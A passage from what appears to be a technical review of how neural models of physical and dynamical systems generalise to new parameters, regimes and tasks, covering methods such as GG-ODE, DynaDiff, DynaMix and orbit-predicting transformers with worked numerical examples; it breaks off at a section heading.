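Newer methods can handle a new version of a system without further training. *Generalizing Graph ODE for Learning Complex System Dynamics across Environments* (Huang, Sun and Wang, 2023) introduces GG-ODE, which has one network for self-dynamics and another for interactions. Both receive a vector that describes the version, which a separate network computes from the opening stretch of a trajectory. Because properties such as temperature stay constant within a version, a training penalty encourages this separate network to give similar vectors for different stretches from the same version.

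Huang and colleagues trained GG-ODE on simulated particles at many temperatures and on water in containers of many shapes, and held out a random fifth of the temperatures and containers. For unseen temperatures, its mean squared error over whole rollouts was 1.08, compared with 1.19 for Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues' graph-network simulator. For unseen containers, the errors were 0.080 and 0.098. GG-ODE's error at temperatures it had trained on was 0.25, so new temperatures remained much harder.

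A robot that drives onto new terrain has to adapt within moments. In *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments*, Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025) trained a set of neural ODEs on varied terrain and modelled the dynamics on new terrain as a weighted sum of them. They used least squares to find the weights from a small amount of data collected on the spot. In simulation, a robot using this model hit fewer obstacles than one using an ordinary neural ODE.

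In the Lotka–Volterra equations, adding −0.5 times the vector field at β = 1 to 1.5 times the field at β = 0.5 gives exactly the field at β = 0.25. If each learned field is wrong by 0.1, the sum can be wrong by 0.2, and this amplification grows as the target β moves further from the training values. No weighted sum of the two fields can describe a predator whose feeding rate levels off when prey are abundant.

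*Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynaDiff, a method that generates all the parameters of a new model at once. It starts from a collection of small networks of about a million parameters, each fine-tuned to one version of the system. A diffusion model, the kind that generates images by removing noise step by step, learns to produce such networks. By default it receives ten frames of the new version and needs no further training.

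DynaDiff was trained on 96 versions of a simulated flow past a cylinder and tested on 400 new ones. Its root-mean-square test error was 0.065, compared with 0.100 for the method of Kirchmeyer and colleagues and 0.115 for LEADS. A network without adaptation had an error of 0.159, and networks trained on the test versions themselves had an error of 0.038.

### From one corner of the parameter space to the other

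The test just described mostly tests interpolation, so Li and colleagues ran a harder one. They trained only on versions of the system where the Reynolds number, which sets how turbulent a flow is, and the characteristic length were both high, and tested on versions where both were low. They repeated this with a smaller and smaller share of versions seen in training, which made the training set more lopsided. The table compares DynaDiff with GEPS, another adaptation method, and Poseidon, a large general model of physical simulations.

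| Share of versions seen | Poseidon | GEPS | DynaDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| 80% | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| 60% | 0.568 | 0.183 | 0.121 |
| 50% | 0.674 | 0.654 | 0.228 |

DynaDiff was the most accurate throughout, but its error grew 3.5-fold. At 50%, its error was higher than the unadapted network's error in the ordinary test (0.159).

The training and test flows also probably shared one regime, because the Reynolds number ranged from 200 to 500 across the whole experiment and the wake behind a cylinder starts to shed vortices at about 47. DynaDiff still received frames from each test version.

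Few-shot methods can handle families that contain a bifurcation if they get data from the side they need to predict. *Meta-Dynamical State Space Models for Integrative Neural Data Analysis* (2024) describes a single model trained on many recordings. The model separated the regimes of a Duffing family and learned a family that starts to oscillate at a critical parameter value. For a new dataset, the method fits a small input network to some trials from that dataset. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation*, instead generate extra training samples from a learned dictionary of typical states, taking the physical parameters into account. These samples interpolate between recorded conditions, so they are unlikely to contain a regime that no recording shows.

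### How data from one regime can locate a tipping point

Predicting a tipping point before it happens requires extrapolation in the parameter. It is sometimes possible, as the pair of coupled double-well units shows, whose low attractor disappears when the coupling strength D reaches about 0.278. While both units are in the same state x,

dx/dt = −(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) + Dx

Suppose the recordings come from D = 0.1 and D = 0.2, and some start high enough to pass through x = 1.35 on their way down to the low attractor. The rate of change at x = 1.35 is −0.240 when D = 0.1 and −0.105 when D = 0.2. If D enters the equation linearly, raising it to 0.3 adds another 0.135, which makes the rate +0.030. The state can then no longer fall past 1.35, and a state that starts at 1 rises through it. The tipping point is D = 0.278, where the rate at 1.35 reaches zero.

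The same recordings may not show where the state goes next. Above the tipping point it settles at 3.32, close to an attractor that already existed at lower D but in the other basin. If no recording started in that basin, the unseen-basin problem applies, and the model can forecast the jump accurately but be wrong about where the state settles.

### Why features fail beyond the training range

Neural networks with learned features rarely extrapolate this well. When researchers train them on many versions of a system without providing the control parameter, the learned feature often tracks that parameter, sometimes linearly. Trede and colleagues report that earlier models still could not reach a new regime by extrapolating this feature alone and needed data from that regime. They attribute this to three mismatches between the models and typical physical equations.

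They assume that the true equations have the form f₀(x) + p f₁(x), with p the control parameter. The Lorenz system, with its usual constants and the heating ρ as the control parameter, is an example:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The Jacobian of the Lorenz system has the rows (−10, 10, 0), (ρ − z, −1, −x) and (y, x, −8/3). At any given state, ρ affects only the entry ρ − z, which is linear in ρ.

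For ρ above 1, the system has two equilibria besides the origin, at x = y = ±√(8/3·(ρ − 1)) and z = ρ − 1. The table lists their positions and the growth rate of small deviations from them, which is the largest real part of the Jacobian's eigenvalues at each point.

| ρ | Position, x | Growth rate of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±4.90 | −0.60 |
| 22.5 | ±7.57 | −0.07 |
| 24.74 | ±7.96 | 0 |
| 28 | ±8.49 | +0.09 |

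In a network with an unrestricted θ_v, the feature can change all nine entries of the Jacobian. Trede and colleagues prove that any unwanted dependence causes an error in the Jacobian that grows in proportion to the parameter. The eigenvalues can then drift by a proportional amount, which can create a false bifurcation or remove a real one. In the Lorenz system at ρ = 28, an error of only −0.1 in the growth rate would make the unstable resting points look stable.

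Their proof assumes that training does not constrain the unwanted dependence at all. This assumption is too strong if the recordings cover the state space well, because a wrong entry in the Jacobian then changes the predicted rates and raises the loss. Training is more likely to leave the dependence small than arbitrary, but even a small one can do harm here.

**One feature has to control both position and growth rates.** The resting points of the Lorenz system move outwards as √(ρ − 1), while the Jacobian at a fixed state changes in proportion to ρ. A one-variable caricature shows why a single feature struggles with this. On one linear piece of a ReLU network, let the model be

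dx/dt = −kρx + h_c + h_vρ

with a slope proportional to ρ. It rests at x = (h_c + h_vρ)/(kρ), which has the form A − B/ρ. If we choose A and B so that this agrees with the true positions at ρ = 5 and ρ = 22.5, the model rests at 8.01 when ρ = 35, where the true value is 9.52. However large ρ becomes, the model's resting point never passes 8.80.

Trede and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the model's Jacobian grows correctly, the model's resting point levels off with a ReLU-like activation function and grows at most logarithmically with a bounded one such as tanh. A second unrestricted feature can fix the problem within the training range, but it also gives the model more unwanted ways to change outside that range.

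The flow map over a finite time step can be nonlinear in a parameter p even when the vector field is linear in p. For dx/dt = px and a time step of 0.1, a recurrent network must learn to multiply x by e^(0.1p), which is 1.105 at p = 1 and 1.221 at p = 2. A straight line through these values gives 2.15 at p = 10, where the true factor is 2.72. In one dimension, a learned nonlinear feature could compensate. With several variables, the curvature includes the term ½p²J₁²Δt², where J₁ is the part of the Jacobian that p multiplies and Δt is the time step. The matrix J₁² is generally not a multiple of J₁, so rescaling one feature cannot produce both. Neural ODEs avoid this mismatch because they learn the vector field.

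### The remedies and a limit on extrapolation

To guard against unwanted dependence on the feature, Trede and colleagues restrict θ_v, the part of the parameters that the feature multiplies. They write θ_v as a product of two thin matrices, which limits the number of independent ways the feature can act, and add a penalty that pushes the entries of θ_v towards zero. They leave θ_c unpenalised because it does not interact with the feature.

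To separate position from growth rates, they use two features. A dynamical feature adjusts only the parameters that affect the Jacobian, and a positional feature adjusts only the constant that the network adds to its output, which shifts the vector field by the same amount at every state. The two features can then vary differently with ρ, for example one linearly and the other as its square root.

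They have no cure for the curvature that a time step introduces. Instead they derive a test for how far a recurrent network can extrapolate. If Ĵ₀ + lĴ₁ is the learned Jacobian of the flow map and I is the identity matrix, the test computes

R(l) = ½(Ĵ₀ − I + lĴ₁)²

and accepts values of l for which the size of R stays below a chosen tolerance. For dx/dt = px this is ½(pΔt)². With a tolerance of 0.005 and a step of 0.1, the model is reliable up to p = 1, and halving the step doubles the range to p = 2.

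A researcher can compute R from the trained model alone, but a small R does not guarantee a good forecast. R measures only the error from the time step, so the model may still be wrong in other ways. R can also be large at values where the model would do well, because it includes second-order terms that a straight line in l could fit.

This mismatch is almost absent from the two systems in the experiments. In the Lorenz system, J₁ has a single nonzero entry, off the diagonal, so J₁² is zero. In the Selkov model, J₁ is zero. The mismatch would appear in full if a recurrent network extrapolated in a coupling between units such as the predation rate β in the Lotka–Volterra equations, because J₁² then has the nonzero entries y² and xy.

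### Across the onset of chaos

In their Lorenz experiment, Trede and colleagues trained neural ODEs on 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, with ten trajectories for each. At all of these values the system settles at one of two fixed points. They tested the models at 30 values up to 35. A chaotic attractor appears at ρ ≈ 24.06 alongside the fixed points, which lose their stability at 24.74.

They compared the highs and lows of x in the true and predicted long-run behaviour at each value of ρ, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Models with and without the restriction on θ_v did about equally well in the training range. The unrestricted models failed at the transition to chaos, while the restricted ones reproduced the true behaviour well beyond it. Recurrent networks gave similar results. At ρ = 29, the restricted network recovered the chaotic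 attractor, while the unrestricted one came to rest.

The model had to extrapolate in ρ, but probably not very far in state space. Between about ρ = 13.9 and 24.06, a Lorenz trajectory can wander chaotically for a long time before it comes to rest. The training trajectories started from widely scattered states, so they probably include such stretches. If so, the model had training data from much of the region that the chaotic attractor fills at higher ρ, and it had to extrapolate only that the wandering no longer ends.

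### Into an oscillation and out again

The Selkov model describes oscillations in the breakdown of sugar by cells:

dx/dt = −x + 0.1y + x²y

dy/dt = b − 0.1y − x²y

The control parameter b is a constant inflow, so it does not appear explicitly in the Jacobian. The system has one resting point, at x = b and y = b/(0.1 + b²). Evaluating the Jacobian there shows that the point is unstable when b is between about 0.420 and 0.790. The system oscillates in this range and comes to rest outside it. Both boundaries are Hopf bifurcations, where a steady state gives way to an oscillation.

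Trede and colleagues trained on 15 values of b between 0.8 and 1.1, where the system always comes to rest. They kept the trajectories short, at 5 time units, so that the data consist mainly of transients. They tested on values of b from 0.3 to 0.8.

Models with separate positional and dynamical features predicted both the start of the oscillation and its end at lower b. Models with a single feature did much worse, and giving them a second unrestricted feature did not have the same effect. These results held for the median of ten training runs, for both recurrent networks and neural ODEs.

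The bifurcation at b = 0.790 lies only 0.01 outside the training range, so predicting it requires little extrapolation. In the training data, the growth rate of deviations already rises from −0.23 at b = 1.1 to −0.005 at b = 0.8. The return to rest at b = 0.420 is harder to predict because the growth rate has to peak at about 0.05 and then fall, and it never falls as b decreases in the training data.

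The prediction is possible because b adds the same amount to dy/dt at every state. The training trajectories started with x and y between −1 and 3, a range that probably also covers the oscillation. A model gets both bifurcations right if it learns the rest of the vector field in this region and that b only shifts it. The new regime in Taylor's dark-energy model also required no new inputs.

For the Selkov model, separating the features produced most of the improvement, and restricting θ_v added no consistent gain. For the Lorenz system, separating the features was not enough by itself, and combining it with the restriction gave the lowest error. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would not know in advance which remedy matters, which is a reason to use both.

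### What "zero-shot" means here

Trede and colleagues call their forecasts zero-shot because they use no trajectories from the new regime, though they do use the value of the control parameter there. After training, each version of the system has a learned feature. They fit a curve relating these features to the known values of ρ or b, read off the feature for the new parameter value, and run the model with it.

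The curve is a power law, a power law that can change sign, or a parabola. The researchers choose between them by holding out some of the training versions, refitting, and checking the error on those versions. The choice affects the prediction. For example, if the positional feature equalled the true position of the Lorenz resting point, a parabola through its values at ρ = 5, 10 and 22.5 would peak near 33 and give 8.23 at ρ = 35, where the correct value is 9.52. The exponent of the power law may range from 0.5 to 1.5, which includes the square root typical near bifurcations, so the fit uses some knowledge of the theory.

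Without labels for ρ, one could still vary the feature and see that the system eventually becomes chaotic, but predicting the value of ρ at which chaos begins requires the labels. The method therefore needs less information than a model that takes the parameter as an input from the start, but the difference is smaller than "zero-shot" suggests.

Earlier forecasts of tipping points, mostly with reservoir computers, needed other information. According to Trede and colleagues, some models took the parameter's value as an input during training. Others treated the system as explicitly time-dependent while its parameter drifted, and one forecast relied on how trajectories behave near the critical point. The table compares these approaches with the adaptation methods.

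| Method | What it trains on | What it needs for the new regime |
|---|---|---|
| LEADS, by Yin and colleagues | Trajectories from several versions | A trajectory, to train a new network |
| Kirchmeyer and colleagues | Trajectories from several versions | A trajectory, to fit up to two numbers |
| DynaDiff, by Li and colleagues | Trajectories from several versions | By default, ten frames |
| Reservoir computers with the parameter as input | Trajectories labelled with the parameter | The parameter's value |
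| Time-dependent reservoir computers | Recordings made while the parameter drifts | A drift that continues as before |
| Trede and colleagues | Trajectories from several versions, with labels used after training | The parameter's value |

A model that depends on time can forecast only one future. Suppose the coupling D between the double-well units starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.01 a year, reaching the tipping point after about 18 years. If someone halts the rise at D = 0.2, the system does not jump, but a model that has learned the drift as part of the dynamics still predicts that it will. A model that takes D as a separate input can forecast both cases.

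Other methods also take the parameter as given. *Symbolic Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) describes a model that learns the map from a parameter, which may vary over time, to the resulting trajectory. The paper reports that the model extrapolated several bifurcations, including a Hopf bifurcation. A parametric version of SINDy can also extrapolate across bifurcations, but a researcher has to specify in its library how the parameter may enter the equations.

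Trede and colleagues replace that library with the assumption that the parameter multiplies a fixed function of the state. If the parameter p enters only as p², the feature can track p² instead without any loss. If p and p² multiply different terms, the model needs another feature, which creates more opportunity for unwanted dependence.

Many coupling strengths, including β and D, satisfy the assumption, but parameters that change the shape of an interaction often do not. Suppose predators eat at the rate xy/(1 + hx), where h measures how quickly they get full, and we know the rates at h = 0 and h = 0.1. At the state (3, 1.5), these are 4.5 and 3.46. A straight line through them gives −0.69 at h = 0.5, which would mean that predators produce prey. The true rate is 1.8. Replacing h by some function of h could straighten the curve at one prey density, but the curves at other densities would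 stay bent.

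## Whether large sequence models learn the law or the curve

All the methods so far rely on something a researcher knows, such as which units interact, what the system conserves or which parameter changed. The alternative is to give a general-purpose model so much data that it might learn the law without this knowledge. The model is usually a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Planetary motion is a good test because a model can predict orbits accurately by fitting Kepler's ellipses, without learning Newton's law.

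### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They recorded the positions of the planets and the sun every week in half of the sequences and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that the model processes a position much like a word in a text. On new solar systems, the model's R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

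The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other because it is tiny compared with the sun's. Every simulated planet therefore follows a perfect ellipse, and Kepler's rules describe the training data as completely as Newton's law does. The two make different predictions only in situations absent from the data, such as two planets passing close to each other. The data therefore again underdetermine the law, and adding more solar systems of the same kind cannot change this.

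To find out what the orbit model had learned, Vafa and colleagues taught it new tasks from very little data and examined how it extrapolated, a method they call an inductive bias probe.

1. Choose a candidate description of the state. In Newtonian mechanics it consists of the masses, the planet's relative position and its relative velocity, six numbers in all.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, here a random weighted sum of the six numbers, and compute it at one moment in each of 100 sequences.
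3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these 100 examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented quantities, which gives 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Take pairs of new inputs and compare the outputs that each copy gives for them. If the model extrapolates from the state, two inputs with almost the same state should get almost the same output from every copy.
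6. Make the same comparison for a reference model that receives the six numbers directly, and check whether the two models agree on which inputs are alike.

For example, weekly and half-yearly recordings of the same planet look very different, but both can end at the same moment, with the planet in the same state. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should treat them alike. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

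Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force. After training on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, it predicted the forces at other moments poorly. They also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions on five random samples, which they call galaxies. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

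| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance r. The formula for galaxy 2 can only vary between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force on a planet falls by a factor of 19,600 between 0.3 and 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun. The same procedure recovered the correct law in all five samples when applied to a simple nearest-neighbour model that received the true state.

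Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five samples come from one fine-tuned model and one test set, so the symbolic regression was fitting the same function each time. It seems more likely that the predictions follow no short formula and the search found a different accidental fit in each sample, though under either explanation the model did not learn the law of gravity.

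The force depends on the planet's mass, but the orbits hardly reveal that mass because every sun in the training data is at least 500 times heavier than its planets. This could have made the test unfair, so Vafa and colleagues took two precautions. They included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to work out the constant m₁m₂ for that system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. The formula recovered from that model was F ∝ m₁e^(−r), which correctly gets weaker with distance but is still wrong.

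In a smaller test, three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a list of positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems, in prompts that did not mention force. Most of the predictions were poor. Much stronger models have come out since, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

A result on the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn roughly what they need to predict the next step. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves, and the models' top predicted moves were legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. For an orbit without disturbances, an ellipse could be enough to predict the next position.

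### An ellipse or a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame three design choices for the failure.

One obstacle to learning the law is the division of space into bins. Each bin starts with its own random vector, so at first the model treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it has to learn the map of space from data. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained vectors in Vafa and colleagues' model with a weighted sum, the R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a good map, a model cannot compute distances accurately, let alone gravity. In Liu and colleagues' sine-wave experiments, doubling the number of bins multiplied the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², by about 2.5, while doubling the data divided it by about 2.2.

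Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this but makes rollouts unstable. Small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, models using plain coordinates predicted better than models using bins at every training set size.

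The remaining choice is the context length, the number of past positions the model receives. By Newton's law, the next position depends on the current position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. Liu and colleagues trained models with different context lengths and tested whether a weighted sum of a model's internal activations could reproduce either the force or the parameters of the ellipse.

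| Context | Force, best R² | Ellipse parameters, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The models with longer contexts also predicted the orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than computing a force from two points. Choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore favour one that fits an ellipse over one that computes the force.

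A model given only two positions has to account for the force to predict the next one. Suppose a planet circles at distance 1 from a sun that pulls with strength 1/r², and we record its position every 0.2 time units. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line gives (1.020, 0.199), but the true next position is (0.980, 0.199). The difference of −0.040 in the first coordinate is the force, −1, times 0.2². A model given 100 positions can get the answer without computing this correction, by continuing the curve.

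Two positions determine the next one only if the sun's mass is fixed. If the sun were twice as heavy, the same two positions could be followed by about (0.940, 0.199). All the suns in the data of Liu and colleagues have the same strength, but those of Vafa and colleagues differ up to tenfold in mass. A two-point model trained on the data of Vafa and colleagues would face the same problem as with the halved β, because one input would have several correct answers. The model with the shorter context therefore solves an easier problem than the one on which the original transformer failed.

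### How to test the claim about unfamiliar orbits

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model must learn the mechanism to achieve "radical out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization". A model that fits curves would be limited to familiar trajectories, while one that computes forces could predict strictly new ones. They present this as speculation, and they report errors only for the kind of orbit the model was trained on.

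To test it, one could train a two-point and a 100-point model on the same orbits and compare them in three new situations:

- A sudden push changes the planet's velocity halfway through the recording. One step later, the two-point model has only positions that reflect the new velocity, so it should carry on correctly. The 100-point model has pieces of two different ellipses in its context.
- The planet starts further out. The training orbits lie between 0.1 and 3.6 distance units from the sun, so at a distance of 6 the two-point model has to extrapolate its learned force. Nothing in its architecture makes the force continue as 1/r², so it may well fail here.
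- The sun becomes heavier. This could favour the 100-point model, since a long recording shows how strongly the path now curves and two positions do not.

If the two-point model passed only the first test, it would have learned the force within the range of its data but not the law of gravity. An obvious third model to compare is a network with explicit interaction terms. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

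### Models pretrained on many systems

Another way to use scale is to train one model on many different dynamical systems and then apply it to a new one. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) does this with DynaMix, a small model of about 10,000 parameters. DynaMix mixes the outputs of several recurrent networks, and another network sets the mixture at each step by comparing the current state with the context.

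DynaMix was trained on simulations of 34 chaotic or cyclic systems and tested on 54 others. For each new system, the model received 2,000 recorded time steps and forecast the next 10,000 without retraining, which is what "zero-shot" means here. Unlike the method of Trede and colleagues, DynaMix needs a recording from the regime it is to predict.

DynaMix matched the long-run behaviour of the new systems better than much larger models pretrained on general time series, and was about as accurate over ten steps. For example, the Lorenz system has a Lyapunov exponent, a measure of chaos, of about 0.87. DynaMix's forecast had an exponent of 0.96. The forecast from Chronos, a large pretrained transformer, had an exponent of 0.02 because Chronos kept repeating a piece of its context. Although DynaMix had never trained on real recordings, it reproduced their distribution of values better than four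 larger models did for six of seven kinds, including brain scans and air pressure but not traffic counts.

These results may seem to show that DynaMix has learned something general about dynamics. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, give a reason for doubt. They simplified DynaMix step by step, checking its performance along the way, and ended with a rule they call DynaBase:

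next state = c′ + α · (current state − c)

Here c is the recorded point closest to the current state, c′ is the point that followed it in the recording, and α is a single number. Suppose the current state is 2.1, the closest recorded point is 2.0, and the next recorded point is 2.3. With α = 0 the rule copies the recording and gives 2.3. With α = 1 it keeps the state 0.1 away from the recording and gives 2.4. With α = 1.01 it gives 2.401, so the gap grows by 1% per step. If the trajectory still stays bounded, this growth produces chaos.

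On the same 54 systems, DynaBase did about as well as DynaMix or better. Even with α fixed at 1.006, a value estimated on other systems, it was comparable to models trained separately on each test system. Its rule contains no equation of motion and takes all its dynamics from the recording. A model can therefore score well on new systems without learning a law, provided that the forecast stays near the recorded states.

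The choice of α also depends on the training objective. When Hemmer and colleagues fitted it to one-step predictions, it was mostly below 1, which rules out chaos, and the forecasts' Lyapunov exponents correlated only weakly with the true ones (r ≈ 0.18). When they fitted it to long-run behaviour, the median α was about 1.01 and the correlation was 0.90.

The rule does badly away from the recording. Hemmer and colleagues recorded the cycle of the Selkov model and started the rule from a state off the cycle. With α = 0 it jumped straight onto the recording, and with α = 1 it never approached the cycle. Refitting α to a short transient improved the vector field but still left a visible mismatch.

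The error would be worse in a system with two basins. In a hypothetical example using the double-well equation, the recording falls from 1.5 to the attractor at 1, and α = 0.9. A state at 2.5 should climb to 3, but the rule shrinks its distance from the recording at every step and brings it down to 1. DynaMix itself is more flexible and handled new starting states in the Selkov model.

Training on more systems has not clearly solved the problem of new regimes. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) pretrained a transformer, Panda, on 20,000 synthetic chaotic systems. It could forecast unseen systems without retraining, including some described by partial differential equations. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports a test of Panda on a food-chain model that can collapse. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, but its long forecasts could drift to a fixed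 point, and it could not reliably detect the collapse. Hemmer and Durstewitz likewise list tipping points and changing statistics among the severe difficulties for DynaMix.

### Familiar positions and actions in new combinations

In robotics and video generation, a "world model" is a network that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. In 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues ran an early test of whether video models learn physical laws. They trained video generators on simulated moving and colliding balls, and the generators failed outside the training range, often imitating the closest training example.

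*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding test. The physics is unchanged, every position, angle and action is within its training range, and only the combinations are new.

The training data come from experts with a fixed goal. In the Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Suppose the agent is at position x on a line to the left of the block, and the expert always takes the action a = +1. The correct prediction for its next position is x + a, but x + 1 also fits the recordings perfectly, although it ignores the action. The two predictions differ when a = −1. Nam and colleagues found signs of this shortcut in trained models, whose predictions responded less to a change of action where the expert's goal constrained the behaviour most.

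Eight new tasks build on four existing base tasks. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block, and in Stack-T it has to push the block into a new orientation. A planner searches for actions that, according to the world model, reach the goal. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for four models that work from images and for a transformer that receives the true positions and angles. All the models were trained only on the base tasks.

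| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (base) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg (base) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 68.7 | 92.0 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 16.7 |

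The true-state model performed well on Avoid-T, so three image-based models probably collapsed there because of how they process unfamiliar images. Sensorimotor, the image-based model that did not collapse, also learns to infer the action from two successive states, which forces it to represent what actions do.

The true-state model did much worse on the new tasks that require contact with an object, Stack-T and Extract-Peg, than on the two that do not. Its one-step prediction error was 1.2 times its Push-T level on Avoid-T, but 476 times on Stack-T. The tiny Push-T error inflates these ratios, but the error on Stack-T is still far larger than on Avoid-T. Success rates alone would be weaker evidence, because contact tasks may also be harder for the planner, and no model was trained on the new tasks to show how high success rates could be.

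Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to how causes combine. In free motion, the new position is roughly the old position plus the effect of the action, so a model can handle new combinations of familiar values. In contact, the effect of a push depends jointly on the agent's position and the block's position and orientation. They show that a model can still generalise if each part of the next state depends on only a few variables and the training data cover those variables jointly. Separate pairwise interaction terms are based on the same idea.

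### Common rules against rare ones

The physics can also differ between training and use. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailWorld, a benchmark in which objects look the same but differ in bounciness and relative mass. The model first receives a video of a collision, which reveals the rule governing the objects. It then sees half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and has to predict the next five seconds.

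Rare rules make up 5% of the training samples, and the most common rule appears up to 16 times as often as a rare one. Every rule and every starting state occurs in training, but the test uses pairings of the two that do not. For each test scene, the benchmark contains two futures, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a common rule, so researchers can check which one a wrong prediction resembles.

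The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions for five methods, including RIFT (Xiao and colleagues' new method) and MaNGO (which adapts a graph network to new dynamics).

| Method | Two-dimensional scenes | Three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| MaNGO | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| Kirchmeyer and colleagues | 0.261 | 0.193 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 (video generator) | 0.438 | 0.587 |
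| Wan2.2 (video generator) | 0.469 | 0.686 |

Xiao and colleagues used the two video generators, both large pretrained models, without fine-tuning. The generators' large errors show that they predict these collisions badly, but not that they are biased toward common rules, since they never trained on TailWorld's mix of rules. The main evidence for such a bias is an example in which MaNGO's prediction after a collision follows the common rule instead of the demonstrated one. The paper's title is therefore broader than this evidence supports.

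Favouring common rules is also reasonable when a demonstration is ambiguous. It becomes a mistake when the video settles the question, and RIFT makes the trade-off explicit. It scores each rule by

(misfit to the demonstration) − τ · ln(number of training examples)

and picks the lowest score. If a common rule has 16 times as many examples as a rare one, the rare rule wins only if its misfit is lower by more than 2.77τ. Setting τ to 0 removes the preference, and this does not require retraining the model.

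### What another action would have done

An observed outcome can also reveal a hidden disturbance, such as a current that pushes a boat off course. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers where the boat would have ended up if it had taken a different heading in the same current. It proves that no number of ordinary recordings can determine this, because they never show two actions under the same disturbance.

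Suppose one action produces a random number U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a second action produces U in system A and 1 − U in system B. Recordings of either action are uniformly distributed in both systems. But if the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in system A and 0.1 in system B.

To fix this, the paper assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. It predicts the outcome of the other action by taking the observed outcome, adding the model's prediction for the other action, and subtracting its prediction for the action taken. If a boat normally moves 2 units in whichever direction it heads, and this time it headed north and also drifted 0.5 units east, then heading east would have taken it 2.5 units east. On four simulated systems, this correction raised the R² of these predictions from 38–46% to 86–96%, using the same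 trained models.

The correction fails at sudden contacts and when the disturbance multiplies the action. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 80% of its normal thrust, so a command of 2 moves the boat 1.6. A command of 4 would have moved it 3.2, but the correction gives 1.6 + 4 − 2 = 3.6.

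## How generalisation is measured

DynaBase, a rule that shifts pieces of a recording, matched the long-run behaviour of new systems even though it contains no law of motion. Whether that counts as generalisation depends on the measure used.

### Why point-by-point error misleads

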